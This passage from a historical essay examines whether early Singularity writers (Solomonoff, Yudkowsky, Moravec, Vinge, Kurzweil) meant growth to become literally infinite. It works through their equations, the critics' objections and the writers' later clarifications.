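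His explanation of why the hyperbola had to end is more general. In hyperbolic growth with k = 1, the time the population would take to grow by a factor of e at its current rate equals the time left before the singularity. This time was 300 years in 1730 and 100 years in 1930. Population growth depends on human lives, so it cannot keep speeding up once this time is shorter than a life, and the formula should fail some decades before its singularity. The smooth equation leaves out the scale of the human lifespan, much as Edwards's theory of polymers leaves out the scale of atoms.

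Yakovenko also predicts future population, with much less success. He replaces T − t in the formula with √((T − t)² + τ²), where τ is a cut-off time of 32 years. This changes almost nothing long before 2030, but at 2030 the expression equals τ instead of zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. At the current increase of about 70 million people a year, the world has probably passed that peak already. The formula is also symmetrical about 2030, so population would fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. That is an average loss of 75 million people a year, which would require births to almost stop, since only about 60 million people now die each year. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, and although its forecasts of the peak have been moving earlier, a peak in 2030 followed by so steep a fall is hardly believable. Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade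 or two would not alter his main findings, which is fair for his findings about the past.

### From population to progress

The Doomsday equation describes population. It does not directly describe technology or thought, where later writers expected the Singularity. Half a century before von Foerster, the American historian Henry Adams tried to date the end of thought in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). Adams supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, would lead to an electrical phase of about seventeen years and then a last phase of about four, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. This rule does not produce a singularity, because repeated square roots approach one, not zero. It gives an endless series of further phases whose lengths approach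 one year, and Adams has an end date only because he stopped at the third phase. The date also depends on the unit of time, since the electrical phase lasts five years instead of seventeen if the phases are counted in months.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a more careful connection in 2019, when he argued that a singularity had been on its way and was cancelled around 1960. He describes a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so growth keeps accelerating. He cites estimates of how long the world economy took to double. Until about 1960, the doubling time shrank along a line that pointed to zero in the early twenty-first century, and then it stopped shrinking. He thinks the loop broke when families became smaller, because wealth no longer produced more inventors, and the machines it still paid for, such as tractors, could not invent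 anything.

Alexander himself labelled this interpretation "very speculative", and parts of it do not fit the record. He writes that 1960 was the last year von Foerster's equation held, but population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s, and its growth rate kept pace with the curve's until the mid-1970s. The loop between people and ideas is also his reading of the model. The 1960 paper bases its argument on people cooperating against nature and has no separate equation for technology. If Yakovenko is right that growth changed abruptly around 1700, the long steady trend that Alexander says was cancelled is partly two different trends joined together.

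Alexander says that nobody expected the population to become infinite, which agrees with what TIME reported in 1960. But he also says that Kurzweil took the economic infinity seriously and expected some event to bring it about, though he quotes nothing from Kurzweil in support. Alexander himself argues that if AI systems could do research, money could once again buy more researchers and the loop could restart, but some other bottleneck would presumably stop growth before it became infinite.

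## Which early writers derived an infinite point for machine intelligence, and did they believe it?

Between 1985 and 1999, three writers derived an infinite point for machine intelligence: the machine learning researcher Ray Solomonoff, the teenage futurist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each put numbers or equations to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Only Yudkowsky wrote as if computing power would really become infinite, and within two weeks he called the argument implausible.

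### Solomonoff's infinity point

Long before Alexander described his loop, in which money buys machines that do research, Solomonoff (1985) had written an equation for it. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* imagined a machine that could solve problems in mathematics, science and industry about as well as a person. Solomonoff could not say when it would arrive, because it depended on a general theory of problem solving that might be one to fifty years away. Once the machine existed, he thought it should take little more than ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match all the world's creative computer scientists. He then asked how fast this combined community of scientists and machines would grow.

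Let c be the size of the community, starting at 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff's two equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In the first equation, money adds researchers at whatever computing then costs. In the second, the cost falls at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that a community of size 1 halves the cost every four years, which makes A about 0.173. A community of size 2 would halve it in two years. Together the equations give

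dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

For large c, this is the rule x' = x² with a constant in front, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the infinity by only about 17 years.

To date the "infinity point", he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, that would fall to about 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million a year would then add a tenth of the original community in the first year (R = 0.1), and the infinity point would follow about 11 years later, around 2036.

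Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and most physicists take the same view of the centre of a black hole. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was the steady fall in computing costs, which had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming to cut costs by several more factors of ten, but for those not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He predicted instead that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years.

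That forecast is less cautious than it sounds, because the factor of 100 depends on the equation holding almost until the date at which he expected it to fail. In his model, the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point and a hundred times only six weeks before. By then costs would be halving every two weeks, and a dollar would buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start of the 11 years.

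Solomonoff doubted his inputs but not the model. He suspected that he had underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. He also suspected that he had overestimated, by at least the same factor, the hardware needed to match the whole community, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate people can. He thought the two errors would partly cancel.

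He compared a hundredfold community to a century of science arriving in one year, with relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all introduced together. People might not have time to adjust, but he thought the machines would have better models and more computing power, and would forecast the results of social action better than anyone had before, so he did not expect a prediction barrier. Some limits would remain, for example because publishing a forecast can change people's behaviour.

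### Yudkowsky's halving intervals

Yudkowsky derived an infinite point from a series of shrinking intervals. In November 1996, on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, the economist Robin Hanson had objected to him that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied in a few lines. He argued that because computer power doubles every two years, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years of work as the researchers experience them. He concluded that "computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence" and added, "Mathematically, I believe it's called a 'singularity'."

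He put the same argument into an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced two days later. A 2005 blog post, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, quotes a later version of its opening. Two years after machines reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, and the following ones take six months, three months and so on. The total is

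S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

The terms after the first add up to half of the series' total, S, so S = 2 + S/2, and S = 4. After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain. When the machines are a thousand times faster, about a day and a half remains. When they are a million times faster, two minutes remain, and the next doubling takes one minute. This is hyperbolic growth in steps. The machines do two subjective years of work in every interval, so the total subjective time is infinite even though only four calendar years pass.

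The date depended on the figures Yudkowsky used. In a letter to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, he put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and computers at 10¹². Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at eighteen months each. At that rate the series adds up to three years instead of four, so he arrived at about 2025. *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson 1998) quotes a passage of the essay in which computers reach human equivalence around 2035. The version in the 2005 blog post has 2021.

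The passage Hanson quotes sets no physical limit on the process. Yudkowsky even calls it "a fairly pessimistic projection", because only the machines' speed improves, not the quality of their thought.

The argument assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes 50% more work than the last, the intervals are 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the infinite point still arrives after eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra work, every interval lasts two years, and growth is exponential. Hanson had raised this possibility, but Yudkowsky told him that speed alone would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up". That is wrong, because difficulty that doubles with each step removes the infinite point.

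Others on the list attacked the same assumption. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step to subjective years needed an argument. In the same thread, William Kitchen (1996) pointed out that circuit-layout programs, simulators and compilers were already helping to design new computers. The two-year doubling time therefore already included some feedback, and Kitchen expected intelligent machines to shorten it to a new constant value. Damien Sullivan made a similar point in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998). He wrote that each chip helps design a faster one, and he saw no reason why the next step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

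In a 1998 post, Hanson also objected on historical grounds. The number of people developing computer hardware had grown over half a century, but as far as he knew, the pace of improvement had not risen in proportion. Nor did he expect doubling their number the next year to double the pace. He had no figures and asked whether anyone did.

These objections show that the evidence did not support Yudkowsky's assumption, though it could still be true. As long as people do part of the work, faster computers speed up only the rest. Yudkowsky returned to this in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asking how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only the computers of 1998. He could not give a figure, but thought anyone who expected progress to fall back to its 1998 level would be "way off base". If he is right, the speed of progress depended mostly on human thought, and we can learn little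 from the historical record about what would happen once machines replaced it.

Even then, two human-equivalent years of thought would not produce a new chip in a minute unless a factory could also build it in a minute. The series omits the time that manufacturing and experiments take. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a recent analysis from the research organisation Forethought, makes this delay central to its model, in which faster-than-exponential growth ends once the feedback loop can get no shorter.

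### What Yudkowsky said afterwards

Yudkowsky's own retreat began in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), the letter that gave the date of 2025. He wrote it on 28 November, twelve days after his post about infinite computer power. In it, he calls the arguments he has just listed "actually totally implausible". He considers them too optimistic because steady doubling runs into limits; bacteria multiplying in a dish never come to weigh more than the Earth. But he also considers them too pessimistic because bacteria, unlike the machines he had in mind, have no intelligence to apply to the problem.

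A few days later Yudkowsky was helping to draft a form letter to introduce outsiders to the list's ideas. *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, which Sullivan posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), quotes him as calling the doubling argument the easiest to understand and an "Attention-catcher". When Sullivan doubted that the argument had any predictive power, Yudkowsky answered that the letter was "memetic engineering", meaning the design of ideas to spread, rather than philosophy. Sullivan thought this would backfire because the people most worth reaching were the most likely to notice the flaw.

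In his announcement of the essay, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) says its purpose is to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", so the infinity was not the main point either. His claim would hold just as well if the machines' speed levelled off.

Yudkowsky (1998) explained the passage most fully in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a reply to Hanson's criticism that year. He called the passage an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument". He wrote that continuing the eighteen-month doubling forever "is not justified", and neither is assuming that machines would have the same abilities as people. He had called the scenario "pessimistic" because it leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He still expected the Singularity to arrive between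 one hour and one year after the first machine of greater-than-human ability.

Hanson pressed Yudkowsky for a quantitative model, but he refused. He wrote that the kind of equations economists use had never predicted the course of humanity, so it was "utterly absurd to extend them to superintelligence". He could have drawn an impressive graph from past trends, but thought that would be dishonest.

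*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) sets out his alternative, a feedback loop without numbers. A more intelligent program can rewrite its own code to be more efficient, and greater efficiency makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. The process stalls if each gain leads to a smaller one, but it continues if each gain leads to one at least as large, and the program may eventually improve its hardware too. "Depending on who you ask", he wrote, the reaction goes on forever, reaches infinity after finite time, or dies out at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence. He counted even the last of these as a Singularity. He thought sharp and absolute limits to intelligence were unlikely, but he himself forecast a sudden jump that halts, leaving the program intelligent enough to build new technology quickly.

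### Moravec's equations

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked which assumptions lead to an infinity and how far one can weaken them before it disappears. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) uses two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of its computers V. He begins with V = e^W, so each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. He reasons that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method may halve the computation a task needs, a better chip design may get twice the computation from the same components, and a better circuit may fit twice the components into the same space. Together they make the computer eight times as effective.

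If a fixed number of people do the research, W rises steadily and V = e^t. This is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate equal to their speed, so

W' = V = e^W.

Under this rule, e^(−W) falls by one per unit of time, so it reaches zero at a definite date. If we call that date t = 0, then e^(−W) = −t, so V = −1/t. Knowledge and speed both become infinite at t = 0, in what Moravec calls "a glorious singularity".

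His most realistic version keeps people working alongside the computers, so W' = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). Long before t = 0 this is almost the same as Moore's law, so a forecaster who looked only at that part of the record would see nothing unusual. Near t = 0 it is almost the same as −1/t. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, which happens exactly one Moore's-law doubling time before the infinity, or two years before it if computers double in speed every two years.

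Moravec called his own starting assumption, V = e^W, "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge also takes computing power. He then tried weakening it and was surprised by how far he could go before the infinity disappeared. The table gives the results when computers do all the research. The middle column shows how strongly speed feeds back on its own growth.

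| Speed V in terms of knowledge W | Effect of doubled speed on the percentage growth rate of speed | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| V = W | none | no |
| V = W² | rises by 41% | yes |
| V = e^√W | nearly doubles, once V is large | yes |
| V = e^W | doubles | yes |

Moravec also gave a rationale for V = W². Each computer's power and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge, so their combined power would grow as the square of knowledge. With people still helping, the solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2 and at infinitely many later times. Moravec joked that he liked the one at π/2. The later ones are meaningless because tan t is negative just after π/2, and knowledge cannot be negative.

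Four years later, Moravec (2003) returned to the problem in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, which replaces knowledge and speed with a single quantity x that obeys x' = x^((n+1)/n). This is the 1960 Doomsday equation for population, with n in place of k. If x starts at 1, it equals (n/(n − t))ⁿ and becomes infinite at t = n. A larger n delays the infinity, but in Moravec's words it "never actually goes away" until the exponent is exactly 1.

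Moravec also looked for rules between exponential growth and these powers of x. The rule x' = x(1 + log x) gives exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Squaring the bracketed term gives exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Moravec does not mention that this infinity is an essential singularity rather than a pole, so this growth law fits the strict sense of the phrase "essential singularity" in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Multiplying in more and more logarithms gives ever faster growth that is still finite, and Moravec wondered about the limit of such rules, "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

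In all these cases, the same test shows whether x reaches infinity in finite time. When x grows at the rate f(x), a small increase dx takes a time dx/f(x), and adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the total time required. If the total is finite, as it is when f(x) is x raised to any power above 1, counting it from the start gives the date of the infinity. If the total is infinite, as it is for f(x) = x, x never reaches infinity.

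Many changes to the formula still produce an infinity, but that does not make one likely. The world's knowledge has no unit of measurement, so nobody can check whether speed grows as W or as W². *Re: Hans Moravec*, on the Extropians' list, focused on the model's other assumption, that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power. Hal Finney, who had presented similar equations, expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers. The person replying to him thought the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

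Finney's objection that computing power has diminishing returns affects some of Moravec's cases more than others. Suppose that doubling computing power, V, adds only 41% to the rate at which knowledge, W, grows, so that W' = √V. In the case Moravec found more believable, V = W², so W' = W and growth is only exponential. In the case he had called too optimistic, V = e^W, so W' = e^(W/2) and knowledge still reaches infinity in a finite time.

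### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil compared

Moravec discussed the mathematics with Vinge and Kurzweil in an exchange that Kurzweil's website published in 2001 as the "Singularity Math Trialogue". Moravec argued that almost any feedback stronger than V = W produces an infinity. Kurzweil's own equations from that year use V = W, the only case in the table that does not. He also assumed that spending on computers grows exponentially, which makes the overall growth a double exponential, faster than an ordinary exponential.

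Vinge did not rely on an equation. According to a post by Finney in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge in 1998 expected a speed-up with "the appearance of 'Verticality'". A curve can look vertical without being vertical, as any exponential does on a graph that covers enough doublings.

### How literally they took the infinity

Yudkowsky came first, in mid-November 1996. In the message Hanson was replying to, he wrote that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones and "that's why everything goes to infinity". He dated this infinity relative to the arrival of human-equivalent machines and expressed no reservations. Eugene Leitl (1996) replied on the list within two days that mathematical singularities "are not identical with the technological Singularity", which he described as only a "fuzzy picture" of a future too different to predict.

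Moravec looked for infinities and was delighted to find them. The doubts he raised were about how knowledge accumulates, not about whether physics allows infinite speed. But he introduced the 1999 equations as "making maximal simplifying assumptions", and he rescaled them to remove every constant that could have given a date for the infinite point. He described what followed from the assumptions, and did not write that computers would ever be infinitely fast.

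Vinge's "appearance" of verticality is less literal than that, and close to Yudkowsky's 1998 position, which treated infinity as one of three possible outcomes and not as a requirement for a Singularity. Solomonoff took infinity even less literally. Of the three writers who derived an infinity, only he rejected it in the same paper, remarking that "infinity is a bit high". If we go by the equations alone, Kurzweil took infinity least literally, because his equations never reach it.

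## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

Vinge meant the creation of minds greater than human ones, which he expected to make people's models of the future useless. He did not mean that progress, or its rate, would become infinite, and said so three times in a single set of replies to critics in 1998. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote most of his fiction in the holidays. He came to the idea more through stories he found he could not write than through equations.

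### A novelist's problem

Vinge grew up in the 1950s wanting "interstellar empires (interplanetary ones at the least)", artificial intelligence and effective immortality. He recalls this in the foreword to his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. All of it seemed possible, but the optimism had "inescapable consequences". A future with enough progress for a galactic empire probably also has machines far cleverer than people, so its human heroes no longer matter much.

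Vinge met this difficulty early in his career. "Bookworm, Run!", which he sold to the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with human intelligence. When he proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell wrote back, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The Lifeboat Foundation retells this anecdote from Vinge's collected stories. An author can imagine a chimpanzee that thinks like a person, but not a person who thinks much better than the author. The SF Encyclopedia lists animal characters as one way writers avoid the problem. In James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), for example, a cat and some rodents become more intelligent before the human characters do.

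The problem grew as technology sped up. Vinge told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that "didn't happen for 20 or 30 years". His own solution was usually to hold progress back. One method, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003, is a disaster big enough to return people to a lower level of technology. Another, which he used in his novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, is to make superhuman intelligence impossible in some parts of the galaxy. In a Lightspeed interview, he calls this a "magical assumption". It let him set different kinds of story in different regions of space, rather than having to set them at successive dates.

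Science-fiction writers cannot write the plans and conversation of a mind much better than their own. Infinite speed doesn't pose the same problem, since they easily describe instantaneous travel across the galaxy.

### The black hole

Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that people could always understand the consequences of past inventions, even unexpected ones, but would not understand what followed superhuman intelligence. He liked to say that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Twain would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

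About thirty years later, Vinge told Lightspeed that the name probably occurred to him as he was speaking. He took it from black holes, because "only a few types of information" can get out of one. According to general relativity, an observer outside a black hole that has settled down can learn its mass, spin and electric charge, but nothing else about what fell in. If his memory is right, then from the start the metaphor was about missing information.

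In a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists the column as the earliest printed use it records of "singularity" in this sense. Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

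Vinge compares the Singularity to the centre of a black hole because it is impenetrable, and says that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". Strictly speaking, he has given the centre a property of the event horizon, which hides the inside of the black hole. A reader could also take the comparison as an image of infinity, since the curvature of spacetime grows without limit at the centre, but Vinge emphasizes only the impenetrability. He thinks novelists already feel the effect. He writes that realistic stories about an interstellar future have become impossible, and that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between.

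Physicists also connect the central singularity with a failure of prediction. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at this point "our ability to predict the future would break down". A writer could therefore use the word to mean a failure of prediction without implying infinite curvature.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) has the clearest early definition. Its characters spend years sealed in "bobbles", which isolate them from the passage of time, and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. Surviving records show that inventions that used to take years had begun to take months, then days, before the records stop. To the characters, this is the Singularity, a point at which "extrapolation breaks down" and people need new models that are "beyond our intelligence".

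The shrinking intervals resemble Yudkowsky's later series of doublings, which does add up to an infinity. In the novel, though, the fastest known pace is measured in days, and the definition concerns models. It implies that correct models exist for anyone clever enough to use them, whereas at a mathematical pole the formula is undefined no matter how clever its user is.

Vinge meant the Singularity as a real forecast. In the novel, it comes shortly after 2210 because a plague war has delayed progress. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) quotes an afterword in which Vinge apologises for this "snail's pace" and explains that civilization had to last long enough for him to "hang a plot on it". He wrote that, unless a general war intervened, readers would come to understand the Singularity in the only way possible, "by living through it".

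### The "exponential runaway"

Vinge's best-known account of the Singularity is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He describes four ways it could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could merge closely with computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. All four involve greater-than-human intelligence, which he calls "the essence of the Singularity".

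This is also how Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He writes in the paper that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". He explained the difference again in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts. Vinge understood von Neumann to mean that technology would become so advanced that the situation was unknowable. Vinge agreed that it would be unknowable, but thought the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". He may have read some of his own concern into von Neumann's remark, since Ulam's sentence does not mention knowledge or prediction.

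Several phrases in the 1993 paper make it easy to take the metaphor literally. Vinge writes of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps "in the blink of an eye". He says developments once thought to be a million years away will probably happen within the next century. He also sees no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

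Exponential growth is finite at every date, so the word "exponential", taken strictly, counts against reading the Singularity as literally infinite growth. But Vinge was probably using the word as most people do, to mean very fast. Fitting a million years of progress into a century would require progress to be ten thousand times faster, which is still finite.

Vinge's phrase "still-shorter time scale" comes closer to implying an infinity. If each generation of minds took half as long to build as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time. Moravec built his equations on this kind of feedback and named them after Vinge. But intervals can shrink forever and still add up to an infinite total, as the doubling times of a double exponential do. Vinge does not say how fast the intervals shrink, or that they keep shrinking forever.

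Vinge's argument for the speed-up does not depend on anything becoming infinite either. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring another jump of the same kind. His closest analogy is the rise of humankind among the animals, which was a change from one finite pace to a much higher one.

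Vinge thought the quality of a superhuman mind mattered more than its speed. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind. By this standard, the machines in Yudkowsky's doubling argument would be only weakly superhuman, however fast they became.

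A growing quantity can cross a threshold on a definite date without ever becoming infinite. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as ten billion. If computer power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50. Vinge doubted that the trend would last long enough to close the larger gap. He thought that in that case hardware might level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with powerful machines that never "wake up". That would look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

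In the paper's most mathematical image, Vinge compares the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, which "moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed". He writes that new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, but now seemed to take about eighteen months, unless he was simply losing his imagination with age. When a blunt object flies slightly faster than sound, a shock forms well ahead of it and moves nearer as the object speeds up. At twice the speed of sound, the strongest part of the shock suddenly compresses the air to 4.5 times its original pressure and about 2.7 times its original density. No pressure signal reaches the air ahead of the shock, so the change comes without warning, but it is finite.

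*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly revised version of the paper, left out the shock but kept the "exponential runaway". Its readers had less reason to picture a sudden finite jump, but just as much reason to picture a curve shooting upwards.

### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen people, including himself, and Vinge answered them one by one. He began by reducing his position to two claims, neither of them about a rate of growth: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

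The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a "resistive term" in the equations makes any singularity disappear. Vinge agreed that his version "does not imply that anything become 'infinite'".

Vinge explained the metaphor most fully in a reply to the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had listed three meanings of "singularity" distinguished by the futurist Anders Sandberg: a transformation into something more than human, the point where progress begins to slow, and a wall or "prediction horizon". Vinge said the third was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had taken the word from general relativity, and he assumed that physicists had taken it from mathematics. There, it suggested to him "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He added that he did not claim anything becomes infinite.

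Physicists similarly treat an infinity predicted by a theory as a sign that they need a better theory. But the model that fails in Vinge's case, the ordinary forecast of human progress, may predict nothing remarkable. It fails because it leaves out the new minds.

Peter McCluskey, another commentator, objected to the name. He thought the idea usefully jolted people from expecting change to follow a straight line to expecting an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. But he thought the word's mathematical associations discouraged realistic thinking, because they encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to replace the S with a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He hoped it was not too late for a name less likely to produce "silly interpretations", and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

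Vinge conceded more than McCluskey had asked, writing that the greatest weakness of the term "Singularity" was probably that it "implies that something is going infinite, which I certainly did not mean". He liked "the transcendence" because it avoids the idea of "blowing up to infinity", although it has religious associations of its own.

However, McCluskey was criticising the expectation of an instant change, not quite infinity itself. A square wave never rises above its upper level, and only its slope is infinite, at the moment of the jump. Vinge partly shared that expectation. Elsewhere in the replies he says he thinks the transition will be "superfast", although he hopes for a slow one because it would be much safer. His denial answers the charge that he predicted an infinite quantity or rate, but McCluskey could still object to his expectation of an abrupt change.

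The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people conflated under the name "Singularity": superintelligence, unpredictability, and "Verticality", meaning extremely fast progress. Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and that he expected it mostly by analogy with past progress. On his view, then, a Singularity requires superhuman minds but not extremely fast progress. Those minds could take several years to change the world, and a burst of new technology without them would not qualify.

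Vinge also sketched a future in which hardware improves enormously but no Singularity follows. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining its absence with "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the effectiveness of software can grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do. Thirty years of doubling every eighteen months would make hardware a million times better, but software would gain only twenty of these steps. Vinge took seriously the possibility that programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large systems, though he did not claim that the law was true.

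Hanson had hoped for a specific claim about growth that the group could test. He gave up in a post to the Extropians' list that September, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. His complaint is good evidence against the literal reading, because a critic looking for a growth law in Vinge's concept could not find one.

### Did Vinge change his mind?

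Two statements from 1995, before Hanson's discussion, fit well with Vinge's denial that he meant an infinity. Without them, one could suspect that he dropped the infinity only when critics objected to it, because neither his 1983 column nor his 1993 paper explicitly rules one out, and Broderick writes that Vinge looked at the soaring graph of progress "with the straightest of faces".

In an interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, Vinge said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He did not mention infinite growth.

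The other statement comes from a talk he gave in February 1995 to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery. Broderick reports him saying that exponential growth within any one process is bound to level off, and that long trends are usually "a superposition of saturating curves". For example, if each new technology levels off at ten times the performance of the one before, and a new one takes over every seven years, the best available performance doubles about every 2.1 years on average, even though no single technology improves for long. The trend ends when engineers run out of new technologies. Vinge expected the trend in computing to continue for another thirty years, which was long enough for his argument.

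In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge says exponential growth can collapse, level off or continue. The Singularity belongs to the third case, but growth only has to continue "long enough to create our post-human successors".

The 1998 denial is therefore best read as a clarification, but Vinge did revise his view of how knowable and how powerful superhuman minds would be. What he had called "completely unknowable" in 1995 was now "qualitatively less understandable", and he admitted that a more level-headed picture seemed increasingly plausible to him. He also recalled having suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. This is the nearest he came to claiming unlimited power. When the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits such as the apparent impossibility of faster-than-light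 signals, Vinge accepted that some clear goals are unattainable.

Vinge told Blaschke in 2003 that his opinions had not changed "in any substantial way" since the early 1980s, except on how likely each route to superhuman intelligence was. He had softened his claim about knowability more than he acknowledged, but his views on infinity had changed little.

In the later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explains the mathematical side of the analogy as "a place where some regularity property is lost", and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". A simple example is the absolute value of x, which is x with any minus sign removed. Its graph is a V with the point at x = 0, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. The function is finite and continuous there but not smooth, and extending the left side of the V would not predict the right side.

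The word "necessarily" leaves open that something might become infinite, but Vinge distinguished his idea from theories in which something does. His reading list for the talk includes a 2001 paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted finite-time singularities to world population and economic data. Vinge noted that they had come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

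## Did Ray Kurzweil predict infinite growth?

Kurzweil did not predict infinite growth. Unlike Vinge, he forecast with equations, but they give a finite value at every date, and he has said since 2001 that growth rates will stay finite. The best evidence for reading his singularity as a literal infinity is some loose language and a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) whose trend would reach infinity if it continued.

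### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it. The first effect alone would make growth exponential, but with both, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

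His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

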